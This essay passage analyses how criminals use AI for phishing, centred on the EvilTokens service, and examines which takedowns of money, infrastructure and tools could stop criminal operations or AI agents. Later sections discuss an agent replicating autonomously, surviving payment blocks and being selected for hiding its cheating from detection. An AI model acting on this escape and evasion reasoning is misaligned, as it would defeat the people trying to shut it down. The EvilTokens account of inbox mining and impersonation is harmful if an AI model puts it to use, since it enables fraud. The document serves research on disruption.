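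Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. The figure comes from an economic model, not from criminals' accounts, and a large multiple is easier to reach when profits start small. For example, a campaign that spends $98 to bring in $100 makes $2. Cutting its costs to nothing would multiply the profit by 50, even if the emails deceived no more people. Heiding and colleagues also cite a 2016 simulation in which phishing generally paid so badly that only people with a strong taste for risk would take it up.

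### EvilTokens, February to September 2026

The most complete public example of a criminal service built around AI is EvilTokens, a phishing-as-a-service platform that opened in February 2026. Its operators sold access through Telegram for $1,500 up front and $500 a month after that. Huntress attributes a surge in device-code phishing in March to the service.

Customers used EvilTokens to break into business email accounts and then to decide what to do with them. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports Microsoft's account of how the platform used AI. One assistant helped write emails for particular targets. A chatbot then read the stolen inbox, translated and summarised messages, found conversations about payments, and worked out who trusted whom. It could also recommend a fraud and draft a message in a colleague's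 name. Reading an inbox this way used to take criminals days or weeks, and EvilTokens reduced it to minutes.

Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* that about 1,000 criminals used EvilTokens. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. Roberts (2026) reports in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* that the defrauded businesses included estate agents, banks and healthcare providers. Nobody knows the total loss. Microsoft linked the service to 13 complaints made to the FBI, with losses of about $1.7 million, and considers this figure conservative.

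In August, Microsoft told London's Metropolitan Police about the suspected administrators. On 15 September, Microsoft and its partners used a US court order to seize 50 websites and disable further domains (more than 175 in Kapko's report, 150 in Greig's). Three days later, police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering. They were out on bail when Microsoft announced the action on 22 September. Microsoft called the action its first disruption of an "end-to-end AI-enabled cybercrime service".

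The chatbot tailored its advice using facts about the current victim. To learn from results, it would have needed the outcomes of earlier frauds. Neither Kapko nor Greig reports that EvilTokens recorded which of its recommendations had led to a payment, or changed its later advice accordingly.

People did learn from EvilTokens' success. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* traces the technique back six years, and a Russian group had used it in February 2025, but it became common only after EvilTokens packaged it. Popular rivals such as Kali365 then began adding it to their own services. This is a form of selection in which people copy what works, as they did with replacements for Office macros.

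### Who could have learned from the takings?

The published totals allow a rough estimate of who could learn which frauds paid. With 12,000 inboxes and 1,000 customers, the average customer had about 12. If one inbox in 100 eventually produced a payment, a customer with 12 inboxes would have a chance of 0.99¹², or about 89%, of receiving nothing. If a better strategy raised the rate to 1.5 in 100, that chance would still be 83%. Hardly any customers could tell from their own results which strategy was better.

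The service as a whole could tell which strategy worked better. If customers had tried each strategy on 6,000 inboxes, one would have produced about 60 payments and the other about 90, a gap that chance alone would rarely create. A service that pools results from all its customers, much as an advertising platform does, therefore avoids the shortage of data that limits a lone fraudster.

But it first has to receive those results. EvilTokens charged subscriptions, and its customers kept the proceeds of their frauds, so they had no obvious reason to report them to the service. A service that took a commission would need to know about every payment, as the pharmacy programme behind Storm's spam did. How a criminal service charges its customers may therefore affect what its AI can learn more than the AI's quality does.

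An operator can see from subscription payments whether customers stay. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that helped the investigation, traced about $1.1 million in revenue and found over 1,000 deposits from more than 700 addresses up to June. That is roughly 1.4 deposits per address, while a customer who joined in February and paid every month would have made about five. Many customers may have joined late or paid from several addresses. Others may have left after a month or two, too soon to learn much about which frauds worked.

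If the operators changed the service in response to these payments, they were learning what criminals would buy. What criminals will buy overlaps with what deceives victims, but a customer may also renew because the dashboard is convenient or the support staff answer quickly. The few losses on record averaged about $130,000, enough to pay the monthly fee for more than 20 years. A customer hoping for one success of that size could keep subscribing for a long time without evidence that the tool was improving.

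### Revision after a failure

Criminals' clearest use of AI to correct failures is in programming. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. This process is the same whether or not the program is legal. Greig reports that investigators found EvilTokens to be largely "vibe coded", meaning that its makers told a language model what they wanted and it wrote the code. They almost certainly asked the model to fix some code that had failed.

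This is a feedback loop, but an error message shows only that the software doesn't run, not whether anyone believed the lure. The attackers who visited their own phishing pages before the first victim arrived were doing a similar check by hand. AI can make this checking much faster without making the fraud more convincing.

How much AI helps also depends on who is using it. Hughes and colleagues studied criminal forums and found that coding assistants mainly helped people who could already program, replacing habits such as pasting code from elsewhere and consulting cheat sheets. Beginners got little from them that ready-made scripts didn't already offer. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, likewise concludes that a criminal's skill largely determines how useful AI is. Somebody has to recognise that a program has failed and judge whether the proposed repair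 is any good.

Hughes and colleagues also cite a case from outside the forums, an Anthropic report on espionage groups that used coding assistants. The groups used AI to coordinate ordinary, freely available tools on a larger scale, and did not invent new ones. A published rebuttal argued that many of the groups' attempts had failed and questioned how much AI had improved their efficiency.

There is much less evidence that AI revises lures after they fail. Heiding and colleagues' research tool recorded each click and was designed to use the results to change its instructions, its templates and eventually the model. However, people wrote the instructions that guided the emails in the experiment, and the four click rates compare different kinds of email rather than the tool's emails before and after feedback. The study therefore describes a full loop but doesn't measure how well it would work.

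A chatbot that corresponds with a victim can also revise its approach within a single conversation, for example by offering another explanation if the victim doubts the first. Hughes and colleagues report that AI has had an effect on some romance scams, in which this kind of exchange can go on for weeks. But unless somebody saves what worked, the next conversation starts without it. The chatbot's behaviour would then show no lasting change, so it would not meet the definition of deployed learning.

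Where a criminal could store such a lesson depends on the system. Rapid7, another security company, finds that most criminal AI services in early 2026 resold or repackaged commercial models, or adapted open-weight ones, rather than having their own. Criminals who rent a commercial model can't change its weights, so they would have to keep their lessons in instructions, notes or tools, and the company that runs the model could cut them off. With an open-weight model, they could also change the weights, but they would then face the same problems as legitimate developers, including catastrophic forgetting and misleading feedback, probably with less data and fewer engineers.

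### What criminals say to one another

Most of these cases come from people who investigate attacks. Hughes and colleagues instead studied what criminals write to one another, using CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They collected 97,895 threads that contained AI-related words and started between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025.

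Two researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads closely, and one of them read over 20,000 more. They found much interest in AI but modest effects. Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly stripped of their safeguards or retrained for crime. Many forum members asked for free access, but there was very little discussion of whether the products were useful. Sophos' *AI in the underground* similarly describes many unverified claims and some criminals who remain sceptical.

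The total of 97,895 threads is a poor measure of how many criminals use AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt", and one matching post was enough to bring in a whole thread. When the researchers had a language model sort the collection, it marked only 2,603 threads, or 2.7%, as concerning AI-assisted coding or hacking, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant. The model also found long, detailed discussions of the uses the researchers had asked about but missed other uses that were more common. The researchers concluded that a language model mostly returns what its user already knows to ask for, and that the criminals had found the same.

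That limit matters to the evolutionary view because a population that only copies eventually runs out of variation. AI could supply more variation, but if it mainly produces versions of what its users request, it will produce thousands of new wordings for a familiar fraud long before it produces a new kind of fraud.

The changes Hughes and colleagues considered disruptive were in trades that already relied heavily on automation, such as networks of fake social media accounts and the manipulation of search results. Results also arrive quickly in these trades. Someone who manipulates search rankings can see within days or weeks how many visitors a page attracts and what they are worth. If criminals do start training AI on their income, they are more likely to do it in these trades than in a fraud that pays once in several hundred attempts.

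Such markets also become saturated. Suppose ten operators equally share $1,000 a week from search traffic, and AI lets one of them produce five times as many pages. If income is proportional to the number of pages, that operator's share rises from $100 to 5/14 of the total, or about $357. Once the other nine do the same, each earns $100 again but has more pages to maintain. An AI system trained on the first operator's earnings would have learned that more pages bring more money just before that stopped being true. Hughes and colleagues found signs that this kind of saturation was limiting the growth of AI-related harm.

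They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. If they gathered both samples the same way, AI-related threads appeared about four times as fast in the first half of 2026 as before, at roughly 11,000 a month against 2,600. Mentions of Claude rose especially quickly. Some of the increase could come from wider coverage of the forums, and a thread about AI may be a complaint, an advertisement or a joke. Still, the close reading covers mostly posts from before 2026, when AI agents were much less capable, so its modest findings may understate what criminals do with newer agents.

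The researchers also found forum members worrying that they would lose their legitimate computing jobs to AI. The University of Strathclyde warns that this could push them and others further into crime. If how much criminals gain from AI depends on their skill, an influx of unemployed programmers might change the criminal trade more than a better chatbot for beginners would.

### Why the accounts differ

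Security companies and the forum researchers disagree partly because they study different people. Huntress and Microsoft see attacks that reached their customers, so their figures leave out criminals who tried AI and gave up. The forums include many such people, but Hughes and colleagues excluded organised crime groups and states. Lusthaus found that experienced offenders had already moved into smaller, closed groups after police infiltrated the forums. A team that had trained a model on records of its own takings would have little reason to say so on an open forum.

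Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies benefit from presenting small experiments as a major trend, and the companies seldom publish the data behind their reports. Huntress's chief executive, Kyle Hanslovan, told Axios that he would rather invest in organised cybercrime than in most businesses, but his company is paid to stop that threat. Microsoft also sells security products, but seized websites, traced payments and arrests support its account of EvilTokens, so that account deserves more weight than a percentage without published data.

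The academics are not entirely neutral either. Before they read the posts, their theory already predicted that criminals would invent little, so they may have paid less attention to exceptions. However, they were open about their methods, and other academics can obtain the same database and check their work.

Sources disagree about how well the safeguards built into commercial models work. Hughes and colleagues found that they were reducing harm. Cisco Talos found that they did little to stop the criminals it observed, and in one case a model's objection came only after the attacker had built the tool. Both could be right about the people they studied, because a casual forum member may give up after a refusal, while the attackers a security company catches at work are those who got further.

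The sources agree more about how new this is. According to Rapid7, the main change is in how criminals package and sell access to AI, not in the technology. Early results from Hughes and colleagues also suggest that AI is intensifying and enlarging the existing trade in criminal services, not transforming it. On a Microsoft podcast (2026), Huntress researchers called EvilTokens a warning of what was coming, but they were impressed by its speed, with a fraudulent payment request drafted minutes after a break-in.

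A criminal who makes 100 attempts a day gets as many results in ten days as one who makes ten a day gets in 100. This can speed up learning only if someone records the results. Otherwise, the faster criminal just runs through potential victims sooner. Such records would not appear in forum posts or the emails that security companies collect. They would be on the operators' own machines, as the fake antivirus sellers' records were. The Metropolitan Police seized the EvilTokens suspects' devices in September, and those devices could contain them.

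## What has interrupted criminal loops, and would it work on AI agents?

A criminal loop continues only while its operators can collect money, keep their systems online, obtain tools and stay out of prison. Police, banks and companies have targeted each of these, and researchers have measured some of the results. An AI agent that earned its own money would also need to collect it, keep its systems online and obtain tools, so the results are a rough guide to what might stop one.

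### Cutting off the money

One well-documented attempt to cut off revenue targeted websites that sold counterfeit medicines and software. These sites belonged to sales programmes that paid spammers a commission, typically 40% for medicines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 programmes for about two years by placing orders with them. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had found that three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95% of the spam they studied.

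To use this bottleneck, a brand owner bought something from a site and used the payment record to find which bank had accepted the money for the seller. The brand owner then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank if it kept the seller's account open.

A seller can replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank account takes weeks. Losing the account is also expensive because banks often hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A seller with revenue of $100,000 a week would have about $257,000 held back after 180 days (180 ÷ 7 × $10,000) and could lose all of it.

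Accounts nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. McCoy and colleagues compared what happened next with what happened after accounts disappeared for other reasons:

| Next order from the same programme | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No known complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through another bank | 69% | 45% |
| No later order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

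Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but the table is weak evidence that complaints stopped sales. Among medicine sellers, orders stopped succeeding after 4 of the 32 accounts with complaints and 26 of the 141 without. Among software sellers, the figures were 6 of 16 and 8 of 44, which suggests an effect, but the number of accounts is small. Some sellers may also have refused orders because they recognised the researchers as undercover buyers.

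The software trade provides stronger evidence than these numbers alone. In November 2011 one large manufacturer began reporting every programme that sold its products, and then each new account the programmes opened. Several programmes closed, and a forum member wrote that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" ("OEM" was the trade's name for counterfeit software). This was an exaggeration, as two programmes kept their banks by dropping the manufacturer's products and selling other companies' software, which only the owners of those brands could complain about. A Baltic banking crisis also closed one of the sellers' main banks that month, so the complaints were not the only cause of the closures.

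Customers can be a weak point too. After researchers and police persuaded PayPal to cut off booters, the services that rent out attacks on websites, many booters switched to Bitcoin. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) used the leaked records of a booter called vDOS and found that most of its customers did not switch with it. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) cites a related analysis, which found that only 11% of the PayPal customers had switched. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

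### Closing the services

*Booting the Booters* also measures how police action and other events affected the number of attacks between June 2016 and April 2019. The researchers used the long-term trend and the season to estimate how many attacks to expect, then looked for periods when the actual number fell well below that. The model's coefficient for the FBI's action in December 2018 is −0.393 on a log scale, which means that attacks fell to about 68% (e^−0.393) of the expected number.

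*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to a larger operation that began in December 2022. Multiplying each drop in attacks by its duration gives a rough total for the attacks prevented, in weeks of normal activity.

| Event | Drop in attacks | Duration | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks' worth |
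| Court sentences vDOS operators, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Mirai sentencing and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 sites, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most 6 weeks | At most 2.4 |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear drop | – | – |

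Closing the forum section had the longest effect, although it removed no attack servers and put nobody in prison. It made booters harder to find and took away the place where customers compared them. Closing Webstresser, the largest booter of its time, had little lasting effect on its own. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146%, probably in revenge. The large drop around the Mirai sentencing coincided with other disruptions and varied widely between countries, so the researchers do not treat it as evidence that sentencing works.

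The 2022 operation hit 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five came back, typically within a day, but under new addresses that drew 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks fell overall but recovered within about six weeks, partly because new booters appeared. Some of the drop may have been seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas. Several of the researchers had helped police monitor and rank the booters beforehand, so they had little reason to play down the operation's success.

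The cheapest measure targeted customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. According to Vu and colleagues, the advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds. Growth resumed within a few months of the campaign's end, and similar advertisements elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. The campaign probably worked because many young customers believed that booters were legal, whereas few people who buy phishing kits can believe that those are legal.

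### Seizing the supply of tools

Criminal subscription services can rebuild quickly after police or companies seize their central systems. The security company CrowdStrike reports in *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* that after the March 2026 action against the phishing service Tycoon 2FA, the service's daily activity fell to 25% of its earlier level for two days and later recovered in full. CrowdStrike also found that the service's methods had not changed.

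The action against Outsider Enterprise in June 2026 interrupted the loop at several points at once. Outsider, a China-based service, sold kits for phishing by text message. Expert Insights' *Google And FBI Disrupt China-Based Phishing Service Behind A Million Scam URLs* (2026) reports that it had operated since at least 2023 and, according to Google and the FBI, used AI-based tools. SecurityWeek's *FBI, Google Dismantle ‘Outsider Enterprise’ Phishing Service* attributes nearly 4 million stolen credit cards and about $1.9 billion in losses to the service.

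Google sued the group on 12 June, and the FBI announced its own operation the next day. The major American phone companies supported the action. The FBI seized the main administrative servers, an online shop, thousands of domains and about $100,000 from the group's payment wallets, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*. It also seized the group's Telegram bots, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs*. The seized money was about one dollar for every $19,000 that victims had lost, so the group mainly lost infrastructure.

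Mascellino reports that the security company Group-IB concluded customers had kept using the kit after the seizures. Within a month, Group-IB had found more than 700 new domains using it, compared with more than 10,000 before the seizures. The suspected operator deleted the Telegram channel where the group had sold the kit.

These counts do not show whether the action reduced phishing, because the 10,000 domains have no clear starting date. If Group-IB found them between December 2025 and May 2026, when it was tracking the kit's pages, the earlier rate was about 1,700 a month, and 700 would be a fall of almost 60%. If they had accumulated since late 2023, the earlier rate was closer to 330 a month, and 700 would be a rise. The number of victims before and after would be better evidence, but Group-IB's figures cover only domains.

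Companies continue to go after suppliers. In October, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health industry, acted against a criminal marketplace and two phishing services that together had enabled over a billion malicious messages since January (Ahmed, 2026, *Microsoft Seizes YAM Store and Phishing Kit Domains*). It is too early to measure the results of this action or of September's arrests in the EvilTokens case.

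### Which cuts would reach an AI agent?

The same cuts apply to AI agents, but their force depends on who runs the model.

| Cut | Agent on a hosted model | Agent on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Payment companies can close its accounts | The same |
| Infrastructure | The developer can also block the user | A hosting company can shut down a rented machine, but not one that the operator owns |
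| Tools | The developer can change or withdraw the model for everyone | Nobody can recall the copies |
| People | Police can arrest the operator | The same |

A developer can withdraw a hosted model from every user, which police could not do with Outsider's kit. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o for every user in about a day. But withdrawing a model also takes it away from honest customers, so a developer that finds a criminal user will normally block that user's account.

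An AI account that requires only a new email address is as easy to replace as a web address, while one that requires proof of identity and a good payment history is harder to replace, like the counterfeiters' bank accounts. Blocking accounts also works better if other developers do it too, because otherwise a criminal can move to another model, just as two counterfeiters switched to other companies' software. The software manufacturer got its results by pursuing every new account, but an AI developer can do that only on its own service.

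A blocked user may still be able to reuse what their agent has learned by giving its saved notes, instructions or tools to another model. These may work less well there but still save much of the effort of starting over.

Operators of open-weight models can keep both the notes and the model. Developers can add safeguards before release, but users can retrain a downloaded copy, and no central company sees its conversations. That leaves cutting off the services around the model, such as the phone networks that carry messages, the sites that host pages and the companies that process payments. This can work without anyone knowing which model wrote the messages.

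The success of the British advertisements is harder to repeat with AI agents. A warning can deter a teenager who thought an attack was legal, but an operator who has decided to commit fraud with an agent already knows it is a crime. Changing the agent's behaviour would require new training or instructions from its developer or operator.

Arrests may also matter less. If an agent does the maintenance work that wore down booter staff, police will have fewer people to arrest, and burnout will close fewer services.

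### An agent that pays its own way

An agent without an operator would be the hardest to interrupt. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers that draws on a 2024 discussion by METR, calls this autonomous replication. An AI system would earn money, acquire computing resources, copy itself to new machines and adapt when blocked, all without human help. The survey argues that once a system could do this reliably, shutting down servers would no longer stop it.

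The argument holds only if every step works reliably. According to the survey, today's models can already do many of the steps, but a system that can do each one separately may still fail to keep them all going for months. Its income would also have to cover its costs. When leading models ran fifteen lawful businesses in December 2026, all fifteen lost money. Crime might be more profitable, which is why people who worry about this scenario focus so much on illicit income.

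Repeated interruptions could bankrupt such a system. Suppose it earns $500 a week and pays $300 a week for computing, leaving $200. If a payment company blocks its income for three weeks while the bills continue, it falls $900 behind and needs four and a half weeks to recover. It can survive one such block every seven and a half weeks, but with one every six weeks it would fall further behind each time. As in the counterfeit software trade, how soon the next account is closed matters much more than any single closure.

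The system could avoid the debt by shutting down its rented machines during each block. Unlike a criminal gang, it would have no living expenses, and its files would remain intact. But it could not restart itself after shutting down completely, so a person or another copy still running elsewhere would have to restart it.

People who have debated the scenario disagree about whether computing power would be its weak point. Some think criminal income is hard to prevent but sellers of computing power could learn to refuse such customers. Others reply that renting a machine is an ordinary purchase and that sellers would struggle to pick out the few bad customers among the many good ones. A model too large for one machine needs several linked ones, which are harder to obtain and more likely to be noticed. Smaller models are easier to hide but would probably earn less.

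The bank studies only partly support the first side. Three banks were a good bottleneck because few banks would accept such sellers and arranging a new account took weeks. If hundreds of companies rent out suitable machines within minutes, computing power will resemble web addresses more than bank accounts. A system that ran on machines it had broken into would not have to pay for computing power.

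### Does interruption select for harder targets?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that if copies of a system spread and change, those better at avoiding detection, making money or resisting interference will replace the rest. If the same holds for crime, every takedown would leave police with a more difficult opponent.

About half of the booter services came back after the first wave of seizures, and all of them came back after the second. If each had still had a 50% chance of returning, the chance of a dozen all returning would have been less than one in a thousand. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the weakly committed operators, leaving the determined ones.

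This kind of sorting can raise the return rate even if nobody learns anything. Suppose police close 100 services. Half belong to casual operators with a 20% chance of returning, and half to committed operators with an 80% chance. Ten casual and 40 committed services return, a rate of 50%. If police close those 50 again, two casual and 32 committed services return, a rate of 68%. The remaining 34 services are harder to remove on average than the original 100, but there are fewer of them.

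The evidence is mixed on whether operators also learn to hide better after takedowns. Many online pharmacies began mislabelling their payments after the card network Visa tightened its rules in 2011. Close to 90% of their payments carried the correct label for their trade when the study by McCoy and colleagues began in 2010, but almost half were mislabelled in its last eight months. Tycoon 2FA, however, recovered without changing its methods, so its operators apparently did not need to become harder targets.

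Hiding also has drawbacks. Some pharmacies began demanding identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of the resulting orders went through. McCoy and colleagues considered the disguised payment arrangements more fragile than ordinary accounts, because many banks closed them as soon as they discovered the disguise.

Whether hiding spreads depends partly on how much it slows a service's growth. Suppose an open service has a 50% chance of surviving each round of seizures, and the survivors grow by 60% before the next. The total business of open services then shrinks on average to 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 of its previous size each round. A hidden service has a 75% chance of surviving but does not grow, so the business of hidden services shrinks to 0.75 and their share of the trade falls. If police step up seizures until only 40% of open services survive,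 and hidden services survive as often as before, open business shrinks to 0.64 and the hidden share rises. Tougher enforcement can therefore shrink the whole trade while making hidden services a larger share of it.

Takedowns can also leave a market easier to disrupt. After the December 2018 seizures, one booter held about 60% of the market, and the researchers expected closing it to cause unusually large damage. But after the 2022 seizures, the largest remaining booters stayed about the same size.

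The effect of an interruption on AI agents depends largely on whether its result reaches whatever is learning. If a payment company closes an agent's account and the operator gives up, nothing is learned from the closure. But an operator who records which agents got caught and trains the next version on those that didn't makes the interruption part of the feedback loop, as happened with Williams and colleagues' safety filter.

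To separate learning from sorting, researchers would have to follow the same operators through several takedowns. Operators who return faster each time, or adopt new protections, are probably learning. If operators don't change how they work or how fast they return, but the casual ones leave, the takedowns are only sorting them. A comparison with similar services that police left alone would help rule out changes that were happening anyway.

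Researchers could run that comparison as an experiment with AI agents in a simulated market. They could shut down agents at random in one group and only those caught cheating in the other, then build each group's next generation from its survivors. Random shutdowns would not favour agents that hide their cheating. If undetected cheating rose only in the second group, the way agents were shut down would be the likely cause.
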